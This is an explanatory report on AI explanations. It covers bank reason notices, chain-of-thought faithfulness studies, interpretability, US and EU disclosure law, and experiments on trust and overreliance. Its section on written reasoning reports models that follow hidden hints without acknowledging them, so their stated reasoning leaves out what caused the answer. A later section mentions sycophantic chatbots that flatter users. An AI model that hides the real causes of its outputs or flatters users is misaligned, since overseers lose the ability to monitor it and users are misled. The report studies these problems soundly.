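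An auditor can make all this harder in ways that an applicant with a single letter cannot. She can set the method, baseline and distance before she sees any results, so the bank cannot pick the ones that suit it. She can take real applications, change only the address and submit them through the system the bank uses for its customers. To detect stand-ins such as the shops, she has to compare approval rates between groups of applicants with similar repayment records.

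### Sources and reasoning from language models

A language model can give reasons in ordinary sentences, and users often take these reasons as a report of how the model reached its answer. The model may cite web pages or write out a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models produce before they answer.

A cited source is better suited to justifying an answer than to explaining how the model reached it. If a chatbot gives the dose of a drug and links to the manufacturer's leaflet, a nurse can check that the leaflet exists, is reliable and gives that dose, whether or not the model got the dose from it. A developer who wants to know whether the model used the leaflet can remove it and ask again. If the answer is the same, the model did not need the leaflet and may have added the link to an answer it already had.

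A model's written reasoning is generated text that can be wrong about how the model reached its output, even if it reads like an explanation. Reasoning is called *faithful* when the reasons it states are the ones that actually produced the output. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways reasoning can be unfaithful: stating reasons that played no part, and leaving out something that caused the answer. For a bank that used a language model to assess loans, omissions would be the greater risk. The model might write sensibly about income and debt without mentioning that the applicant's name had changed the decision.

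*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts a model's reasoning as faithful if the model really relied on it, even if the reasoning is mistaken. The paper includes instructions for a second language model to check the reasoning for logical jumps, hidden steps and signs that the first model chose its answer before writing it. The second model can notice a badly constructed after-the-fact justification, but it sees only the text and the answer, so it may miss a convincing one.

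### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Researchers get better evidence by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and checking whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. The hint might be a remark that the user thinks the answer is C, or a hidden label that marks C as correct. If the model chooses C with the hint but not without it, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning would mention it.

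Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind on reasoning models in 2025. When the models used a hint, the rate at which they acknowledged it was often below 20 per cent, a result cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). A comparison that included DeepSeek-R1 was a little more encouraging. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), it found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

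A larger test, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined models' reasoning separately from the answers that users see. Twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answered 498 questions with misleading hints of six kinds. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. In 55.4 per cent of these, the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its visible answer.

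| Model | Cases that followed the hint | Reasoning and answer diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 757 | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 819 | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 903 | 92.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1,018 | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 609 | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,208 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,324 | 19.6% |

The two DeepSeek models are almost 70 points apart, so a buyer can't infer one model's behaviour from another by the same company. The exact rates should be read with some caution because the researchers counted every case in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer, and it would sometimes have made the same mistake without the hint. Still, a person who reads only the final answer will often miss an influence that was plain in the reasoning. An auditor should therefore ask for the full reasoning, and a deployer should not treat the short explanation in the answer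 as a substitute for it.

In another type of test, researchers cut the reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake, and see whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning probably had little effect on the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses inserted errors and reports that the influence of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. This makes sense, because a model can often answer an easy question without intermediate steps but needs them for a hard one.

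A model could pass such a test because it depends on every step it writes, and still leave out the applicant's name. *Lie to Me* mentions research in which models appeared faithful but remained hard to monitor because they had omitted key factors.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for causes that appear in neither the model's written reasoning nor its answer. As a model processes text, it produces millions of intermediate numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers associated with a concept, such as a person's ethnicity, or train a second system to translate the numbers into sentences. They can then suppress a pattern and run the model again. If suppressing the pattern for ethnicity turns a refusal into an approval, the auditor has evidence that ethnicity affected the decision.

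On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that translating a network's internal activity into text is going better, and that Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

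A translation of a model's internal activity is also an explanation, and it can be unfaithful in the same two ways as the model's own reasoning. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model over the internet doesn't have. The bank can still submit the same application under different names and compare the results.

### What lenders must explain in the United States

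The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not accept "you failed to reach the required score" as a reason. In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, told lenders that they must give specific and accurate reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). It also told them not to tick a reason on its sample form unless that reason describes why they refused the applicant (CFPB, 2024).

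The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. The law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the bureau withdrew multiple documents on AI and credit refusals at the same time, and that it might reissue some of the withdrawn guidance. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and not from the guidance, but they have lost the agency's explanation of how the duty applies to AI.

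The bureau has also removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B. The National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over these changes in October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Colorado will soon require more than the federal law. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a refused applicant all the data that the AI used, and give her a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant who sees the data can notice that the bank used her address, even if the bank doesn't list it among its reasons. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law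 has adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

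The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. The judges read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm "actually applied". In the full judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, they reasoned that people cannot contest a decision if they do not understand how it was made. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain the profiling behind the refusal, including why it differed from the favourable score.

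The judges held that a firm cannot satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, which would tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A lender that penalised applicants for their district could try to hide this by mentioning only income, but the judgment also requires it to let the customer understand which of her data it used.

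Checking the explanation is harder. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's, to verify what the firm told her. The EU judges did not give the customer a general right to such material. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm that considers information a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Member states may not make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from her right of access. The customer gets an explanation she can follow, and the authority or court can check it against the evidence.

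Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right against the deployer, here the bank or phone company. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right in the Austrian case, this right can also cover decisions that are not solely automated, such as those made by a loan officer who follows a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

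Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act, but no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until the Act's postponed rules for such systems take effect. While the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission acknowledged in slides for member states, published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect. The final amendment kept this structure, so refused applicants can use the right from 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

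Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use by that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private bank that keeps its old scoring system unchanged therefore seems to have no duty under Article 86 to explain its decisions, though it may still have one under the GDPR.

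### Writing a reason notice and checking it

A bank can prepare one notice that goes most of the way towards meeting all these duties. For the applicant with an income of $38,000 and two missed payments, the procedure would be:

1. **Save the case.** When the bank makes the decision, it stores the inputs, the score, the threshold, the version of the model and anything an employee changed. It can't reliably reconstruct these later.
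2. **Rank the reasons.** It computes attributions with a method and baseline that it has fixed in advance for all applicants. Here missed payments (−0.9) come before income (−0.1).
3. **Find changes that matter to her.** It searches for counterfactuals among facts that she could change or that might be wrong on file.
4. **Rerun the model on each one.** An income of $44,000 gives 1.0, so the bank would have approved the loan. An income of $43,000 gives 0.95, so it can't tell her that "about $43,000" would have been enough.
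5. **Test what the notice leaves out.** It changes each unmentioned input in turn. If a different address would have reversed the decision, the address belongs in the notice, and the bank has a problem that better wording will not solve.
6. **Write it in plain words.** If a language model drafts the text, the bank gives it the reasons from the earlier steps and does not let it supply its own. An employee or a simple program then compares every figure with the saved case.

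The result might read:

> We refused your loan application. A scoring program made this decision, and no employee changed it. The main reason was the two missed payments on your credit record. Your income of $38,000 was a much smaller reason. The program used no other information about you. We would have approved the loan if you had missed one payment instead of two, or if your income had been at least $44,000. If either figure is wrong, you can send us proof, and we will correct it and decide again. You can also ask for an employee to review the decision.

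The sentence about other information is the easiest to get wrong, because a model may receive data that the person drafting the notice doesn't know about. The bank should take the list of inputs from the software, not from that person's memory.

Someone outside the lending team should repeat steps 4 and 5 every month on a random sample of notices, using the system that makes the real decisions. They should also check older notices whenever the bank changes its model or threshold. An applicant may spend a year raising her income to $44,000 because the bank's notice gave that figure. If the threshold has risen to 1.1 by then, she will need $46,000, and the bank will have to decide whether to honour the original figure.

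## Whether reasons help people judge an outcome

A refused applicant can check the reasons in the bank's notice against her own records. The loan officer, who sees the score before making her decision, needs reasons to help her judge whether to accept it. Most experiments on explanations put participants in the officer's position, showing them a program's answer, with or without reasons, before they give their own.

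### What the pooled studies found

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them. If both follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of the people who find a system more explainable than average will also trust it more than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The paper's abstract calls the correlation "moderate", but anything below 0.3 is weak on the scale the paper uses.

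The studies' results also varied. Atf and Lewis report an I-squared of 78 per cent, which means that about 78 per cent of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Judging by the spread they report, the correlation in a new setting could plausibly be from about 0 to almost 0.4. A developer who adds explanations to a product therefore can't count on even a small rise in trust.

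None of this shows whether the trust was deserved, since explanations that raised nurses' trust equally in a good triage tool and a bad one would also produce a positive correlation. Atf and Lewis deliberately counted both the trust people form after seeing all the relevant information and the trust a company instils by showing them a selection. A correlation also doesn't show that explanations increase trust, since people who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer.

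People's decisions are better evidence. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) that used tasks with right or wrong answers. It measured effects in standard deviations, so if people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

| Comparison | Effect on performance | 95 per cent confidence interval |
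|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI without them | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The first row, which a vendor might quote, combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the AI's answer. The second row isolates the effect of the explanation, which is a gain of less than 1 point in the example. In the most careful studies, this effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The studies with the weakest methods found the largest gains, so Haag suspects that the true effect is smaller than 0.09.

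Haag found no significant difference between kinds of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These results give no sign that a counterfactual helps a loan officer spot a bad score, though it may still be the most useful thing a bank can send to a refused applicant. Haag left out experiments that gave explanations only after a task, to prepare people for the next one, so explanations may help more in training than they did in the experiments he included.

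### How reasons make wrong answers more acceptable

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that could distinguish between these possibilities.

They had noticed a flaw in earlier work. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and about 75 per cent of the time with an AI that explained itself. The AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their scores, even if they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Some experiments can't test whether people can tell the difference. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*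 reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw reasons. For the reviews, the program highlighted the words or phrases that supported its answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each option, including the wrong ones.

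On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89 per cent, and those who also saw reasons for that answer got 88. Reasons made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other two tasks either.

The overall figures combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. If an AI is right on 84 of 100 cases, a gain of 1 percentage point on those cases adds 0.84 correct decisions per 100 cases, and a loss of 5 points on the other 16 removes 0.80. A hospital that looked only at total accuracy would conclude that the reasons were harmless, although its staff had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

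The book reviews were an exception, because reasons improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

To make the explanations more balanced, the researchers also had the program give reasons for its two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting the AI helped only if they also found the right answer themselves.

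### Understanding a model without noticing its mistakes

The highlighted words in those experiments showed people only part of how the AI worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better when they can see the whole calculation. In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

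Every participant saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants also saw its formula, which added up a fixed amount for each feature, while the rest saw a black box. Those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although following it would have improved their estimates.

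Participants then estimated the price of an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula had all the information they needed to notice this, but they corrected the price less than people who could not see the formula, and their estimates were worse. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, found the same result.

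Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the apartment's unusual layout. A bank could similarly flag an applicant whose combination of income and debts is rare in the training data. This would probably help a loan officer more than a longer list of reasons.

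Professionals can be misled too. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave clinicians nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and asked them to assess whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause in each case. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

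*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary on the patient-safety website pslhub, reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points from their unaided level when they used an ordinary model with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the model was systematically biased, and explanations did not prevent the decline.

Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes Jabbour as concluding that researchers need to develop explanations that clinicians can understand. Such explanations may help, but the people who best understood the apartment model still missed its biggest mistake.

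### Competence and responsibility

Explanations may make an AI's wrong answers more persuasive by making it seem competent or making its users feel less responsible for the result. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI was wrong half the time, and about half the participants saw explanations of its answers. Over the 12 cars, people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one once on average, and from a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times, so following the AI did them more harm than good.

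People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who found it transparent also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible for the outcome, and people with these views gave up more correct answers. But among people who considered the AI equally competent and equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer such mistakes. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency can both increase and reduce these mistakes.

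This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random. The rest of the evidence is a correlation between people's behaviour and a questionnaire they filled in afterwards, and people who had just followed the AI several times might well justify that by calling it competent. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and giving up correct answers was only about 0.1, which could be due to chance in a group of 200.

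### When reasons do help

A reason can expose a mistake only if somebody checks it, and people are unlikely to check when that takes as much effort as doing the task themselves. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 731 people, who looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, because people could solve those themselves. Overreliance also depended on how much effort the explanation took to follow and how much a right answer paid.

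A route drawn through a maze is close to an ideal explanation because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. Few real tasks allow such a check. If a program highlights "lovely staff" in a hotel review it classifies as fake, the reader still can't tell whether the review is fake. Loan decisions fall somewhere in between. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is two missed payments, a loan officer can quickly confirm in the file that the applicant missed them. It is much harder to judge whether two missed payments justify refusing this applicant, and the explanation doesn't help her do that.

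Reasons also seem more useful when they refer to evidence in the case itself. In the trivia tournaments Gor and colleagues studied, explanations that cited clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. In one game, an AI agreed with the players' answer with 95 per cent confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80 per cent confidence. A player trusted the second AI's citation more because it came from the question's text, and the team switched to that AI's answer, which was right.

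However, the players often judged explanations by surface features. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and checked how well each predicted whether the players would choose the answer. Quotation marks and wording similar to the question were among the best predictors. The best predictors of a correct answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent, as rated with the help of a language model. Only the use of evidence from the question was near the top of both lists. These findings also come from observing games, so the AIs that cited clues may have differed in other ways.

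A third possibility is to show people ranges of feature values that would have led to a different prediction. Röber and colleagues had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw these ranges, and others saw single counterfactuals, the importance of each feature, or no explanation. People who saw ranges made smaller errors in their price estimates than people who had no explanation. When they later had to choose between the AI's estimate and their own, they also chose the AI's more often, except on houses for which the researchers had hidden some of the features.

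The paper's abstract describes ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations, which overstates the result. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and the only significant difference was between ranges and no explanation. The AI's estimates were generally better than people's own, so people who relied on it more would have improved even if they followed its good and bad estimates alike. The experiment therefore does not show that ranges help people recognise a bad estimate.

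### Citations and contradictions in chatbot answers

Chatbots give reasons in fluent prose, often with links, and users may never see an answer without those reasons. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with highlighted words.

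People relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Suppose a chatbot gives the maximum daily dose of a drug as 4 grams and then recommends two 1-gram tablets three times a day, which adds up to 6 grams. A nurse who notices has good reason to look the dose up, even if she knows nothing about how the model works. She can spot the contradiction without leaving the page, so it takes her almost no effort. A developer who trained a model to sound consistent, without making it more accurate, would remove one of the few warnings that ordinary users can recognise.

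Citing sources is less dependable, because a link may reassure people who never open it. Yifan Ding and colleagues, also in 2025, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. They trusted the answers less when they had checked the citations, though people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

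Trust is unwarranted if it persists even when the sources are random. Developers can encourage readers to check sources by making it easier. If a chatbot only links to a 40-page leaflet, the nurse has to search for the dose, and she may reasonably decide that she has no time. If it quotes the sentence that gives the dose and links to that place in the leaflet, she can confirm it in a few seconds. The developer should use an ordinary program to copy the quotation from the leaflet, since a language model might invent it. This is especially important if readers are as impressed by quotation marks as the trivia players were.

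### Making people decide first

A designer can try to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, instead of improving the reasons it gives. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 people: participants had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or click to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need this help less than others.

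The apartment experiments offer some support for deciding first. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than people who had seen the formula in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people who made their own estimates first may have been more likely to notice the odd layout. But they recruited participants separately for each experiment, so other differences could explain the improvement.

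*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study in which eight sleep specialists marked brief disturbances in overnight recordings of patients. Sometimes the specialists had the AI's help from the start, and sometimes they used it afterwards to review their work. In these reviews, their median performance was about 30 per cent better with an AI that explained its answers than with one that didn't.

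Both the explanations and the later timing slowed the work, and most of the specialists preferred help from the start. Seven of the eight would still have adopted the system with minor changes or none. The 30 per cent is a rough estimate because there were so few participants. Kraft and colleagues also judged the specialists partly against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who agrees with the AI.

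People who decide first may still accept a bad answer. The participants who judged car prices gave up correct answers they had already settled on. Others may stick with a wrong first answer, as the trivia teams often did.

A hospital can estimate whether the extra time is worthwhile. If nurses needed one more minute per patient to record their own judgement before seeing the triage tool's, the 5,000 visits in the company's test would take about 83 more hours. The tool missed 28 urgent patients in that test. If the nurses caught 7 of them, the hospital would use about 12 hours of nursing time for each, which many hospitals might accept. If they caught only 1, the hospital would probably do better to use the 83 hours for something else. Nurses who resent the extra step may also enter "can wait" for everyone just to see the tool's answer, and the step would then take up their time without recording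 their judgement.

The hospital could ask nurses for their own judgement first only where the tool is known to be weak. It knows each patient's age in advance, so the screen could hide the tool's answer for patients aged 75 or over until the nurse has entered her own, and show it immediately for everyone else. That would cover 16 of the 28 missed patients and leave most of the nurses' work unchanged. The hospital can't wait for the tool to give a doubtful answer before asking, because the nurse would already have seen that answer.

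## Whether openness raises trust among the public and the people affected

A nurse who notices a mistake by an AI triage tool can overrule it, but a patient can't, and may learn that the hospital uses AI only from a notice on the wall. That notice could change the patient's trust in the tool, in the hospital that bought it, or in the nurse who uses it. Many studies measure only one of these and call it "trust", although the same notice can lower one without changing another.

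### Trust in the system, the organisation and the person

*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) tested public health messages written by AI on 1,500 people. Those told at the start that AI had written the message found it less credible and remembered 17 per cent less of it, but they thought no worse of the institution behind it. When people found out afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. Nobody seems to have suspected AI without being told. A health agency that wants to protect its reputation should therefore disclose its use of AI, though one that cares only about how much people remember has a reason not to.

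*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) examines trust in the system itself. Participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to flatter users and agree with them. A banner that only identified it as AI made no detectable difference. Banners that warned of sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. Lower trust was a sensible response to such a chatbot, but the warnings did little to stop people from following its advice. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) similarly found that labeling persuasive messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect on 1,601 Americans.

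Labels can also move trust in the wrong direction. In an experiment with 433 people, readers who learned that AI had played a part in science texts found the accurate texts less credible and the false ones more credible. An average over all the texts could have shown almost no change, even though readers had become worse at telling accurate texts from false ones.

### Admitting to using AI

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on trust in people who use AI. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people who admitted using AI were always trusted less than people who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that he used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18 per cent when its adverts disclosed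 AI, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20 per cent.

These percentages are hard to compare with those in other research because they depend on where a rating scale starts. A drop from 5 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 7 is 20 per cent, but the same drop on a scale of 0 to 6 would be from 4 to 3, or 25 per cent.

Trust fell even when people who disclosed using AI said that they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its work. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. According to the abstract of *The transparency dilemma*, the loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

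Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the proper way. In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they divide legitimacy into three parts. Using AI may seem unusual for the job (typicality), suggest that the person is avoiding effort (commitment), or make the work seem less sincerely their own (authenticity). They propose that people quickly notice the unusual practice and then wonder about effort and sincerity.

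To test this, they asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse whose managing director had dismissed a colleague by letter. Half were told that he had drafted the letter with ChatGPT. That half gave him an average trust rating of 2.38, compared with 2.81 from the others, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. In about 63 per cent of random pairs with one person from each group, the person who hadn't been told about ChatGPT would trust him more. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be from 0.05 to almost 0.9 standard deviations.

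The director's ratings for typicality, commitment and authenticity also fell, which fits the theory. But Schilke and Reimann measured these three and didn't manipulate them, so the experiment can't establish that one led to the next. People also particularly expect a manager to handle a dismissal himself, and a ChatGPT draft of a delivery schedule might bother them much less. In another part of the research, they asked 130 people about a manager who said she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and only 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate.

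Schilke and Reimann repeated the warehouse experiment themselves and got the same pattern. Other researchers have mostly found a penalty too, though with different tasks and measures:

- In an experiment with 547 people, a text seemed less trustworthy, less authentic and less useful if AI had helped to write it.
- *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped, and that several attempts to remove the effect failed.
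- MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes research on advertising in which disclosure cut the share of people who clicked by 2.23 percentage points.

Research abstracts are an exception. In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), readers who got no information about AI speculated about who had written the text. A disclosure ended this speculation and made the abstract more trustworthy to them, perhaps because they already suspected AI. If so, the penalty for disclosure could shrink as people come to assume that everyone uses AI.

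That idea has some indirect support. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 comparisons of how people respond to AI and to humans. The *Descriptive Statistics* published with the data show that people preferred humans by 0.42 standard deviations in research from 2015 to 2019, but by only 0.12 in research from 2020 onwards. But the newest of these studies is from 2023, and they concern reactions to AI itself rather than to people who use it. A client might come to respect the software and still think less of a designer who charges full price for using it.

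#### Whether the penalty is deserved

The fall in trust might reflect prejudice, or it might correct an impression that was too favourable. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for the second possibility. In the study, 802 British readers played a game with real money. Each reader saw a paragraph of political opinion and decided how much of 20 pence to send its author. The author would receive three times that amount and could choose how much to return, so sending more showed more trust.

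AI had helped with half the paragraphs, but readers weren't told this. They sent writers an average of 1.56 pence more for the AI-assisted paragraphs than for the others. The difference was 2.49 pence where AI had most changed the impression a writer made, and 0.58 pence where it had changed it least. Both kinds of paragraph came from the same pool of writers, so a difference in honesty can't explain the extra trust. AI had made the writers seem better educated, clearer and more confident than they did in their own words.

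A reader who learns that the writer used AI can reasonably withdraw this extra trust, but is probably wrong to conclude that the writer is dishonest. None of these experiments can show how much of the lost trust is reasonable correction and how much is prejudice, because they did not compare how dependable AI users and other people were.

People who disclose often expect to gain from it. In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a small study of crediting AI in social media posts, 11 of 15 creators thought the effort of giving detailed credits would add to their credibility. But one viewer said, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less".

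Someone who understands this has an incentive to hide his use of AI, even though exposure is worse. Suppose he would lose 18 points of trust by admitting it and 30 by being exposed. Hiding it then loses him less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 60 per cent (18 ÷ 30), and readers rarely recognise AI text by themselves. Schilke and Reimann therefore argue that a compulsory disclosure rule needs robust enforcement. Without it, people who obey the rule end up less trusted than those who break it.

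### How much a newspaper should say

News organisations have to choose between a short label and a full account of what the AI did. *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) reports that earlier research mostly found that disclosing AI use in news lowers trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detail would help.

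The researchers recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed data from 34, after excluding six who had not noticed or read a disclosure in at least one session. Everyone read four short articles in each of three sessions, half about politics and half about lifestyle. ChatGPT had either lightly edited the articles or largely written them. Nobody saw a disclosure in the first session. In the other two, some participants saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The rest saw a paragraph that listed the AI's tasks, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

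Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was. They could spend a token to see its source. At the end of each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source the reader checked | 31% | 41% | 46% |
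| Sessions after which the reader would subscribe | 17 of 34 | 14 of 32 | 10 of 36 |

The ratings barely changed. The only significant drop was for lifestyle articles with a detailed disclosure, which scored 9.2 compared with 9.9 without one. Subscriptions fell more, especially when articles written largely by AI carried a detailed disclosure, in which case only 4 of 18 readers would have subscribed. A publisher that relied on the questionnaire would have missed the drop in subscriptions, which mattered most to its income.

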